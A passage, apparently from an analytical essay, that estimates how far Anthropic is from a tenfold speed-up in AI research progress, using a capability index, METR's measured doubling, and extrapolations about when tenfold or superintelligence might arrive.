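The capability index gives a sense of how far Anthropic is from a tenfold speed-up. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 was worth 22 points on Anthropic's version of the index. An advance of that size took nearly a year and a half at Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15 points a year, and takes about nine months at its present pace. It would take less than eight weeks at ten times the earlier pace.

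Even a company that has actually doubled its pace would need a further fivefold speed-up to reach tenfold. By the rough calculation given earlier, that would require its researchers' effective labour to grow another 40-fold, unless the company also found a way to run many more useful experiments.

The measurements do not show how quickly Anthropic is approaching that point. Going from twofold to tenfold takes another 2.3 doublings. If the speed kept doubling every year, as it did between October 2025 and October 2026, it would reach tenfold in early 2029. But METR's main analysis compares the average pace before and after a single date, so it can't show whether the pace is still increasing, though it may be. dprkay suspects that the speed-up was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. Cotra considers a much faster path, in which the acceleration compounds and a naive extrapolation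 leads to superintelligence within a year.

A tenfold speed-up would also be harder to measure quickly enough. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. At ten times the baseline pace, the company would make about two years' worth of progress during an assessment that long, and its models would quickly saturate benchmarks that are already nearly saturated.
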